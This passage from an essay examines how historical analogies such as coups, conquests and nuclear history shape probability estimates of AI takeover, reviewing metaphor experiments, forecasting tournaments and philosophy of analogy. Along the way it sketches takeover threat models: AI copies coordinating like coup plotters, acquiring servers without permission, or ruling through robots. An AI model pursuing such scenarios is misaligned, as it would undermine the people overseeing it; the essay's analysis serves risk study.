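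Students disagreed about whether Bush corresponded to Winston Churchill, who led the early opposition to Hitler, or to Franklin Roosevelt, the US president. But 34 of the 42 (81%) matched the United States of 1991 to the country of the leader they chose, so those who chose Churchill usually chose Britain. In a second experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of World War II, all accurate but with different emphases. Two of the histories stressed the leader of one country and the war effort of the other. Even after reading these, 86% of the students who gave clear answers matched Bush and the United States to a leader and his own country.

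The match students chose for one country also affected their matches for others. In the first experiment, some students matched the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s. Half of those who also found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. None of the students who had matched the United States with Britain chose Britain for Saudi Arabia as well.

The same thing can happen with precedents for AI takeover. Two people who both compare AI systems to the East India Company will draw opposite conclusions if one compares humanity to Parliament and the other compares it to Bengal.

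Spellman and Holyoak come close to claiming that the comparison with the Second World War led the United States to fight in 1991. Their experiments can't confirm this, because they told students to assume the comparison and did not test whether it changed anyone's view of the war. But they also describe earlier research that suggests how a poor comparison can survive careful thought. People tend to recall a past case because it looks similar on the surface, then pay more attention to whether the causes match once they have it in mind. Someone could reason carefully about Cortés without asking why he came to mind before Montejo, whose first campaigns in Yucatán failed.

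### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus or a real wild animal in a city. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, but to catch the animal and then cage or kill it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then gave other people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, but the statistics were identical. The researchers sorted people's proposals into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. They varied the method over five experiments:

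| How people met the metaphor | Answers counted | What was measured | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases throughout the report | 455 | Share proposing enforcement | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | Share proposing enforcement | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor in the report, but people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand | 220 | Share proposing enforcement | 64% | 65% |
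| One word in the first sentence | 178 | Share choosing to learn more about police or prisons | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | 172 | Share choosing to learn more about police or prisons | 31% | 36% |

Changing one word moved support for enforcement by 17 percentage points, although most people favoured enforcement either way. However, some people only asked for more police, and they might have wanted officers to prevent crime rather than punish it. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified these answers by what people thought the police were for, support for enforcement was 59% with "beast" and 37% with "virus", so the metaphor changed which policy had a majority.

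Thinking of a synonym for "beast" before reading about crime had no effect, so the word alone was not enough. The metaphor also had no clear effect when it came last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read afterwards. If so, a writer who opens an essay on AI with the conquest of Mexico will influence readers more than one who mentions it at the end.

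The fourth experiment suggests how a small initial effect could grow. People who read "beast" were more likely to want information about police and prisons, and reading it might then strengthen their preference for enforcement. Someone who first hears AI takeover described as a coup may similarly read a great deal about disloyal insiders before considering how AI systems might buy a power station.

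Few people realised that the metaphor had affected them. In the first experiment, only 3% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read (*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, 2013). Asking forecasters whether a comparison has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

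Other researchers have not always found the effect. Steen and colleagues (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with the Addison report and added a version without a metaphor. They found no difference between the beast and virus versions. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that they repeated both of their earlier sets of studies and got the same results as before. They also stress that public opinion on social issues shifts over time, which could matter when a team reuses a text several years old.

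The evidence still favours some effect, but it would be unwise to rely on the 17-point figure. If moderate changes to an experiment can make the effect disappear, we can't assume it will be as large for a different subject.

### Forecasts about real events

Crime policy is partly a matter of values, whereas a claim about AI takeover is a forecast. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments on whether lessons from history change what people expect to happen. Most of the 1,282 participants were in Belgium, France and Britain.

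In the first two experiments, people read one of two explanations for the Second World War. One blamed the harsh treatment of Germany in the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, and the other blamed the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read an invented newspaper article saying the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear negotiations with Iran. Finally, they divided 100% among three things Iran might do, including building weapons. If the history lesson mattered, people who read about Munich should have been more worried by a conciliatory policy, and people who read about Versailles by a tough one.

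This did not appear overall in either experiment. It did appear among people who said they knew little about current affairs and Iran's nuclear programme, clearly in the first experiment and only as a tendency in the second. Better-informed people mostly ignored the lesson.

In the third experiment, some participants read that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented something worse. Both groups then answered questions about Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State. Ghilani and colleagues report that people who read that the strikes had backfired expected less from the Italian intervention. However, their table of unadjusted averages shows the opposite, and the two groups' initial views were too similar for the statistical adjustment to explain the reversal. Somebody should recheck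 this result using the published data. The fourth experiment compared Catalonia with Kosovo and found no effect.

Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would put the average person in one group ahead of about 53% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Among less informed people, the effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise that figure to about 59%, but this result was only borderline significant under the more cautious of two ways of combining the experiments.

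These effects are much smaller than those in the first crime experiments, possibly because people already had opinions about Iran but none about Addison. For most of the public, AI takeover may be more like Addison, because they know little that could counter a vivid comparison. Specialists know far more about AI, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, so it isn't clear that their knowledge would similarly help them resist the comparison's influence.

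### The decision to fight in Vietnam

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines decisions made by people who, unlike volunteers in an experiment, had something at stake. In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. They compared Vietnam with the Korean War, Munich, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

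Khong argued that historical comparisons shaped Johnson's choices and did not just justify a decision he had already made to fight. To support this, he looked at which form of intervention Johnson chose, as well as the decision to intervene. Munich and Korea both seemed to show that the United States should resist aggression, but Korea also gave reason for caution, because China had entered that war in 1950 after American troops advanced into the North. Johnson turned down the harshest military options and escalated gradually, as we would expect of someone who feared a repeat of 1950. If he had only wanted an excuse for war, he could have used the Korean comparison to support a much heavier attack. Khong also drew on records of private discussions, where officials had less need to impress the public.

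This makes it more likely that the comparison with Korea influenced the choice, but doesn't prove it. Officials also try to persuade each other in private, so a comparison in a secret memo can still be a justification for a choice made on other grounds. Johnson also had other reasons to fear China, which bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. He might have escalated gradually even if the Korean War had never happened.

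Johnson also heard the opposing comparison from George Ball, a senior State Department official, who warned that the United States could fail as France had. Johnson overruled him. Something other than the comparisons must have helped decide which one Johnson believed. His existing views may have done so, and if they did, the comparison partly caused his choice and partly reflected it. Unlike psychologists, who can repeat a study using the Addison report without the word "beast", historians can't test what Johnson would have decided without the Korean analogy.

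### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

AI policy researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. These works use different parts of nuclear history for different purposes. Some study the years before the first atomic bomb, when a few physicists tried to keep their discoveries secret. Others study the arms race, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or the safety rules for power stations.

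Critics object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies that researchers use the comparison in at least three ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar.

First, the nuclear comparison gives people concepts. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. Second, the comparison helps people identify policies that may fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of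 the works Hatz reviews concludes that rivals would likewise reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Third, the comparison makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

Working out why a comparison fails can lead to a more practical idea. Many of the works discuss whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", and most analyses emphasize that the model fits poorly, partly because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Some researchers therefore propose controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a small number of suppliers.

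None of these three uses produces a probability. A researcher can learn from the Baruch Plan without believing that AI is as dangerous as the atomic bomb, so the nuclear comparison's popularity does not show that it has made researchers more worried. Hatz also selected works that explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history, which leaves out people who considered the comparison and found it useless.

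### Whether comparisons explain the disagreement about AI

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the risk of human extinction and tried to change each other's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

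| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures are several years old and concern extinction rather than takeover, but they show how far apart two well-informed groups can remain after a long argument. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

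Different starting points could produce this pattern. Under the rules of probability, someone who receives new evidence should multiply their odds by a factor *L*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis:

odds after = odds before × *L*

Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.38% and another at 3%, and both see evidence that multiplies the odds by five. They should move to about 1.9% and 13%, but the second forecaster's odds will still be about eight times the first's. If people start from different reference classes, sharing evidence will not bring them into agreement unless some of it bears on which class is right.

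The choice of classes could also create a gap this large. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction ranged from 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combined the same historical evidence, and both groups' medians fall within that range.

But the tournament does not show that this happened. Two people could start from the same base rate and disagree about *L*, for example because one expects AI to improve much faster. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters' written explanations contained little quantitative modelling and a lot of speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do. The Institute's follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. A worldview might include a favourite reference class, such as past technologies that people feared and survived, but it might equally include opinions about how quickly societies change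 or how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Someone may choose a comparison because it fits such opinions, as Johnson may have done with Korea.

The experiments on metaphor also suggest that one exposure to a comparison would not be enough to raise a forecast of extinction from 0.38% to 3%. In the first crime experiment, the odds that someone proposed enforcement were a little over twice as high when crime was called a "beast" as when it was called a "virus". The same effect on the odds of extinction would raise a forecast of 0.38% to about 0.8%. This is only a rough guide, because choosing a policy is different from estimating a probability, and some people have thought about AI through one comparison for years.

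A direct test would give people the same scenario about escaped AI copies, describe it as a coup to some and as an invasive species to others, and ask both groups to estimate the risk as a probability and choose a policy. Judging by the work on crime and Iran, the description could well affect the answers, especially among people who know little about AI. It might change their choice of policy more than their estimate of the risk. To learn whether comparisons explain why experts disagree, researchers would also need to ask forecasters which past cases they started from, then check how much those who started from the same cases still disagree.

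## Whether past events can give a probability of AI takeover at all

After months of argument, the median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still put the risk of AI destroying humanity about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Narayanan and Kapoor think we should expect such disagreement, because no past event can be used to estimate that risk. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a forecaster starts from coups or from invasive species.

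### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction, but they consider losing control of superintelligent AI one of the central uncertainties, so their argument applies to takeover too. It has five steps:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it acts on a probability, it must be able to explain where the number came from.
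2. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by citing past cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.
3. A forecast from past cases is only as good as the likeness between the process that produced those cases and the process that will produce the new one.
4. No past process resembles building a superintelligent AI or losing control of it. No theory fills the gap, and judgement has nothing else to draw on.
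5. These probabilities therefore can't justify policy.

The likeness in step 3 is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough to set a price. Political events are harder to match to past cases. Before 2015, no country had left the eurozone, and Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think past events are a far worse guide to extinction from AI. They say we can learn nothing from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.

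A theory can sometimes replace precedents. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI company or a parliament will behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", and that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insight. They also largely agree that people may assign probabilities to unique events. But they object that these particular estimates are too poorly supported for governments to act on, which is close to the practical problem that Hájek left unsolved.

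Step 4 is convincing about whether AI systems will attempt a takeover, but less so about what happens afterwards. The copies might need soldiers to obey them, and past coups are some evidence of how soldiers choose sides. But that evidence helps us estimate only one factor in the calculation. If the chance of an attempt could be anywhere between 0.1% and 90%, the chance of a takeover is uncertain by a factor of 900, however well we know the other factors.

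### Whether a good record can replace a reference class

People often trust a weather forecaster because her past forecasts were accurate, without asking about her methods. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't justify the same trust in forecasts of very unlikely events.

Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other never goes below a floor of ε = 1%, so she reports 1% even for an event with a one in a million chance. To find out which is better, we could compare them using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy:

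- The forecasters differ on only a share ε of events, and on those their scores differ by roughly ε. The average difference is therefore about ε².
- Luck also affects the scores. Over *N* forecasts, its effect on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.
- The difference becomes visible only when 1/√*N* is smaller than about ε², so *N* must be around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts.

With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion. We therefore can't tell from someone's excellent record of forecasting elections whether their 1% estimate for AI takeover should have been one in a million.

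The result matters less when the estimates are high. If one person says 10% and another says 90%, a few dozen of their forecasts can show which of them tends to exaggerate. But it would still be unclear whether skill at predicting elections carries over to AI.

### What a number can do without a reference class

Some forecasters reply that a probability can be useful even if nobody can derive it from past cases. People disagree about what "unlikely" means, and a number makes the disagreement visible. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They use the example to show that people misread numbers, but without the number, nobody would have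 known how much they and Khan disagreed.

Numbers can also reveal that a person's beliefs conflict. If *T* is an AI takeover and *E* is some earlier event, the rules of probability require that:

P(*T* | *E*) ≤ P(*T*) / P(*E*)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of takeover at one in a million, and the chance that AI systems shut down a national power grid at 1%. After such a shutdown, she could raise her estimate of takeover to at most one in 10,000 without contradicting those figures. If she knows she would raise it to one in 1,000, she can tell without any reference class that at least one of her figures is wrong.

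A series of forecasts can also show how opinion responds to news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But Russia had invaded its neighbours before, and forecasters could soon check the answer, whereas AI takeover has no precedent and forecasts of it can't be checked soon.

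These replies show that forecasters have good reasons to write down numerical estimates, but not that the estimates are accurate, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on the estimates mostly stands.

### Which way uncertainty points

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought those policies should also help if the risk is high.

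Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to persuade whom in a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, describes a cruder mistake: arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make this mistake, since they want governments to act on the risk.

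*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* explains that uncertainty reassures some people and alarms others because they disagree about what happens by default. Suppose a forecaster has an argument for a 10% risk but gives it only a 50% chance of being sound. Her estimate falls to 5.5% if she would otherwise have said 1%, and rises to 30% if she would otherwise have said 50%. Doubting the argument moves her estimate towards her default, and choosing a default looks a lot like choosing a reference class.

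A government can sometimes act without settling this. Let *C* be what a measure costs, *L* the loss from a takeover, and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. Ignoring its other effects, the measure is worth its cost if the probability of takeover is above:

*C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a takeover would cost $1,000 trillion. An audit rule that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of takeover is above 0.01%. A long halt in development that costs $10 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%. If we use the tournament's medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, both groups should support the audit rule, but only the experts should support the halt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, *r* is negative and no probability justifies the halt.

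The formula breaks down if *L* is infinite, because then any probability above zero justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

Another of their readers pointed out that researchers can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but can't do the same for AI. AI exists only if people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of takeover is therefore hard to interpret unless it is tied to a particular policy. But a forecaster can still compare the chance of takeover under two specific policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

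### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a game of reference class tennis in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The dispute was about whether AI that improves itself would transform the world:

- A contributor to LessWrong compared this idea to earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true.
- The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He extrapolated that the economy would next double every one or two weeks.
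- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which humans began designing things that evolution could not. Anyone who expected business as usual at those moments would have looked foolish.

Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that AI had belonged to his class all along. Yudkowsky therefore dislikes the game.

Yudkowsky does accept the outside view in some cases. Suppose a student plans to finish an essay eight days early. She planned to finish her last three essays nine or ten days early, but finished them one or two days early. We should ignore her plan and predict that she will finish about one day early. This works because the old essays differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. In an earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, he doubts that the outside view works across processes with very different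 internal causes. His example is the ancient Greek argument that life must follow death because waking follows sleep.

AI takeover fails this condition. Coups differ in many ways, but humans carried out all of them. Yudkowsky prefers to reason directly about causes and accept vague conclusions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, without saying when. But vague predictions are hard to test, and Hanson asked how accurate other people's predictions had been when they reasoned from abstractions such as "intelligence".

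Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this five years before. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have none. It would consist of predictions of events that people said were unlike anything before, and we could count how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose that class, and asked why he did not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that people are strongly inclined to treat their problems as unique, and that the inside view is often so bad that even a crude outside view is a big improvement.

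Hanson's class would be a useful check on people who announce unprecedented events, but it lumps together prophecies of the apocalypse and forecasts of the atomic bomb. A low success rate would be a reason to be suspicious of such announcements, but it wouldn't show which of them to believe.

### Base rates in forecasting tournaments

Freitas-Groff points out that the best forecasters in Tetlock's research typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. If Yudkowsky's condition were strictly necessary, base rates would be useless for most political questions, since events such as a Greek exit from the eurozone are not repeats of a familiar kind of case. These forecasters did well even though they could have chosen many different reference classes for each question, so having several candidate classes is not enough to make base rates worthless.

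However, forecasters in these tournaments usually learn within months whether they were right, so they can find out which kinds of reference class mislead them. They also compare governments with other governments. Someone choosing a class for AI takeover has neither advantage. Some of the missing feedback could come from forecasting smaller events, such as whether copies of an AI will pay for their own servers for a month without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of well-defined AI milestones over forecasts of extinction.

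Freitas-Groff responds to reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their rates still indicates a reasonable range. Comparing the classes also shows which one someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be about AI takeover.

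The second benefit is real, because it turns a dispute about a number into a dispute about whether AI resembles early humans. The first is smaller than it sounds, because the top of his range for extinction is more than 1,600 times the bottom. The range is also reliable only if at least one of his six classes resembles AI closely enough, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. If they are right, averaging the classes would not produce a reliable estimate.

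### When people can dismiss every precedent

The opposite mistake is to let no precedent count. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 post on a blog about AI policy, argues that the case for existential risk depends on doing this. It gives three examples:

| Evidence that the risk is overstated | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for millennia | Slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien |
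| Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise anything | A sufficiently intelligent system would find something to maximise |
| Computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself | A system smarter than us would find a way around the limit |

According to the post, these replies come from a concept of intelligence, not from observing any system. They place superintelligence outside every sample, assume that enough intelligence removes any obstacle, and leave the future system so vague that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. Neither past events nor the failures of present systems could then count against the risk. The post says this premise explains why some well-informed people put the risk at 0.01 and others at 0.5, but it offers no data to support that.

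It also points out that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives. If people can't agree on the causes of past events, they should be even less confident that they can deduce what an unprecedented system will do.

A commenter who claims to be an AI agent replies that if we know too little to say that AI differs from past cases, we also know too little to say that it resembles them. The commenter concludes that both sides should be very uncertain, and that this uncertainty favours caution because the stakes are so high.

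A second commenter defends setting some precedents aside. In their view, the history of electricity and television may be a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but not to whether AI will automate all mental work, because AI has a clear way of doing so and television had none. This seems right, since a forecaster who ignored such differences would have to treat every invention as an average one.

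Sceptics can also choose precedents that suit them. In later work, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual change can still be different in kind. Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use past technologies to forecast adoption while rejecting every reference class for extinction, since these are separate questions. But they can't then treat slow adoption in the past as strong evidence that people will keep control.

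### A test for setting a precedent aside

A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* suggests where to begin. When two things look alike, they often have similar causes, so the likeness counts for something until we see signs that the causes differ. A person who wants to set a precedent aside should therefore be able to answer four questions:

1. What caused the outcome in the past case?
2. Which specific fact about AI removes or changes that cause?
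3. What could we observe, before any takeover, if that supposed fact were false?
4. Which precedents on their own side does the same difference weaken?

Two claims that "this time is different" show how the test works. In 1939, physicists could explain why a uranium bomb would be far more powerful than any earlier explosive. Splitting uranium nuclei releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical reaction does, and they could check in a laboratory whether each split released enough neutrons to cause others. In the late 1990s, some investors said the old rules of business did not apply to internet companies, but many could not say which rule had changed or what losses would prove them wrong.

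Here is how the test applies to some claims about AI takeover:

| Claim | What could count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Juntas fall when people stop obeying, but an AI regime with enough robots would not need people | Robots still can't run and repair a power station alone | Passes |
| Human plots leak because any plotter may inform, but copies of one model decide alike | In staged plots, some copies report the others | Passes |
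| Rebels need supplies, but a superintelligence would find a way around needing chips | Nothing, until someone says how | Fails |
| Humans displaced other species, but AI is only a tool | Nothing, until someone says what being a tool prevents | Fails |

A failed claim can be repaired by defining its terms so that it can be tested. If "only a tool" means that AI systems do nothing their users didn't ask for, the attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim. If "find a way around" means running on a tenth of the chips, engineers can measure progress towards that.

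The fourth question reveals when someone applies a difference selectively. Someone who says that AI is too unlike humans for failed coups to reassure us can't also cite Cortés as evidence that AI could take over, because he was human too.

A claim that passes may still be false, so it usually justifies giving a precedent less weight rather than none. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all juntas fall within ten years, but that an AI regime would have only a 5% chance of falling in that time if robots had replaced human workers. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that robots will have replaced them should put the regime's chance of falling at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. The history of juntas contributes 20 of those 23 percentage points.

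### Which uses of precedent survive

Despite these objections, a precedent can still be used to explain an idea or to show that something is possible, because neither of these less demanding uses depends on a probability. Showing that something is possible still requires that the same cause could operate with AI.

Past success rates can help estimate what happens after a takeover attempt begins, but only where people in familiar roles would decide the outcome. For example, the record of coups is a reasonable starting point for estimating how officers would respond to orders from plotters they could not see, but a poor one for estimating how copies of an AI would respond to each other.

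Past events can't give an overall probability of AI takeover, because they provide almost no evidence of how likely AI systems are to attempt one. A forecaster may still give a number, but she should say that it rests mostly on judgement about AI.

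## Standards for choosing and using a comparison

Supporters of almost any comparison will say that the cause in the past case could also operate with AI, so people need a way to tell good comparisons from bad ones.

Logic textbooks often advise that an analogy is stronger the more its source and target have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is probably colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and in that respect more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so this similarity is a reason to think life on Mars is less likely now than it was then.

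A feature that makes an AI more similar to a successful conqueror can also make it less likely to take over. Cortés, for example, had to fight other Spaniards while conquering Mexico. An AI whose copies fought each other would resemble him more closely than one whose copies were united, but it would be less likely to win.

### Hesse's and Bartha's tests

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse separated the likenesses between two cases from the causal relations within each. She set out analogies in tables like this one, which compares a coup by officers with a coup by AI systems:

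| Officers | AI copies |
|---|---|
| The plotters hold trusted positions | The copies hold trusted positions |
| The plotters command soldiers | The copies command no soldiers |
| Undecided officers join whoever they expect to win | Undecided staff and officials might do the same |
| The government falls | The copies might take control |

Reading across a row shows how alike the two cases are, which Hesse called a horizontal relation. Reading down a column shows what leads to what within one case, which she called a vertical relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought an argument from analogy had to meet three requirements:

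1. The source and target share features that people can observe.
2. In the source, those features have a causal connection to the outcome, and we have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks a property or causal relation that is essential in the source.

For example, physicists once studied heat by comparing it to a fluid. Hesse thought this comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat can turn into other forms of energy, because the total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows.

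Her requirements rule out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and crooked path. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve features and attraction to metal points, but the comparison was still a good reason to do the experiment he proposed.

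Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, sets a looser test. It requires a clear statement of how the source's known features lead to its outcome, but the connection need not be causal. It can be, for example, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. The features this connection depends on are the critical features. The comparison passes if we know that the target has at least one critical feature and don't know that it lacks any.

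Which features are critical to a comparison depends on how the source case works. If a coup is a battle, command of soldiers is critical, and the comparison fails because the AI copies lack it. If a coup is a coordination game, as Naunihal Singh argues, the critical feature is that undecided people join the side they expect to win, and the comparison may hold. People who disagree about whether an AI could stage a coup may therefore be disagreeing about why human coups succeed, a question they can investigate.

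A comparison passes Bartha's test more easily when we know little about the target, because we then know of fewer features that the target lacks. This would be a serious flaw if passing made the outcome probable, but Bartha concludes only that the outcome is a serious possibility and worth investigating.

### Norton's objection to general rules

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each inference must be justified by a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

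One of Norton's examples is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon in 1610. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the moon's dark part and grow until they joined the advancing sunlight. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth at sunrise and calculated that the moon's tallest mountain was about four miles high. According to Norton, this inference was justified because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. The Earth was just a convenient example, and Galileo could instead have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

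A comparison can be reliable for one question and unreliable for another about the same thing. In the 1930s, for example, physicists began comparing the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. The comparison predicted a nucleus's energy levels badly but gave a good estimate of the point at which it becomes unstable and splits. Norton stresses that physicists learned where the comparison worked by checking its predictions against measurements, without any rule for weighing similarities against differences.

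Norton objects that Hesse's and Bartha's rules become increasingly elaborate but still leave some crucial step to intuition. Hesse, for instance, requires a causal relation, but philosophers disagree about what counts as one. Bartha accepts that no universal rule exists and says he never meant to supply one. His main objection to Norton is that the fact of analogy is often what people are trying to discover.

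Bartha gives the example of some nineteenth-century physicists who compared the light from hydrogen atoms to the sound of a tuning fork. They had no separate evidence that atoms behaved like tuning forks, so under Norton's theory they had no justification for the inference. The comparison eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it gave them a reasonable hypothesis to test. He also points out that Norton offers no method for finding the fact of analogy.

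People who compare AI takeover to past events are more like the physicists with the tuning fork than like Galileo. Galileo already knew how shadows work, but nobody has established a general fact about seizing power that covers both army officers and language models. Bartha's test therefore suits someone who claims only that an AI coup is worth studying. Someone who uses coups to forecast how an AI takeover would go should have to meet Norton's standard by naming such a fact and giving evidence for it.

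### Tests of forecasting from past cases

A good argument from analogy can still produce an inaccurate forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether using past cases more carefully would help experts predict decisions in eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid, and a quarrel between neighbouring countries over a dam. The experts read a short description of each conflict, disguised where necessary, and saw a list of three to six possible outcomes.

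Some experts simply chose the outcome they expected. Others used a method called structured analogies:

1. The expert lists as many similar past cases as possible.
2. The expert notes how each case resembles the new conflict and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict.
4. The researchers take the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

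The breakdown below comes from Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper of the same name. The first three percentages are averages across the eight conflicts, and so are the percentages for experts who listed one case and for experts who listed more.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
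| Structured analogies, experts who listed one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts who listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Structured analogies, experts who listed two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

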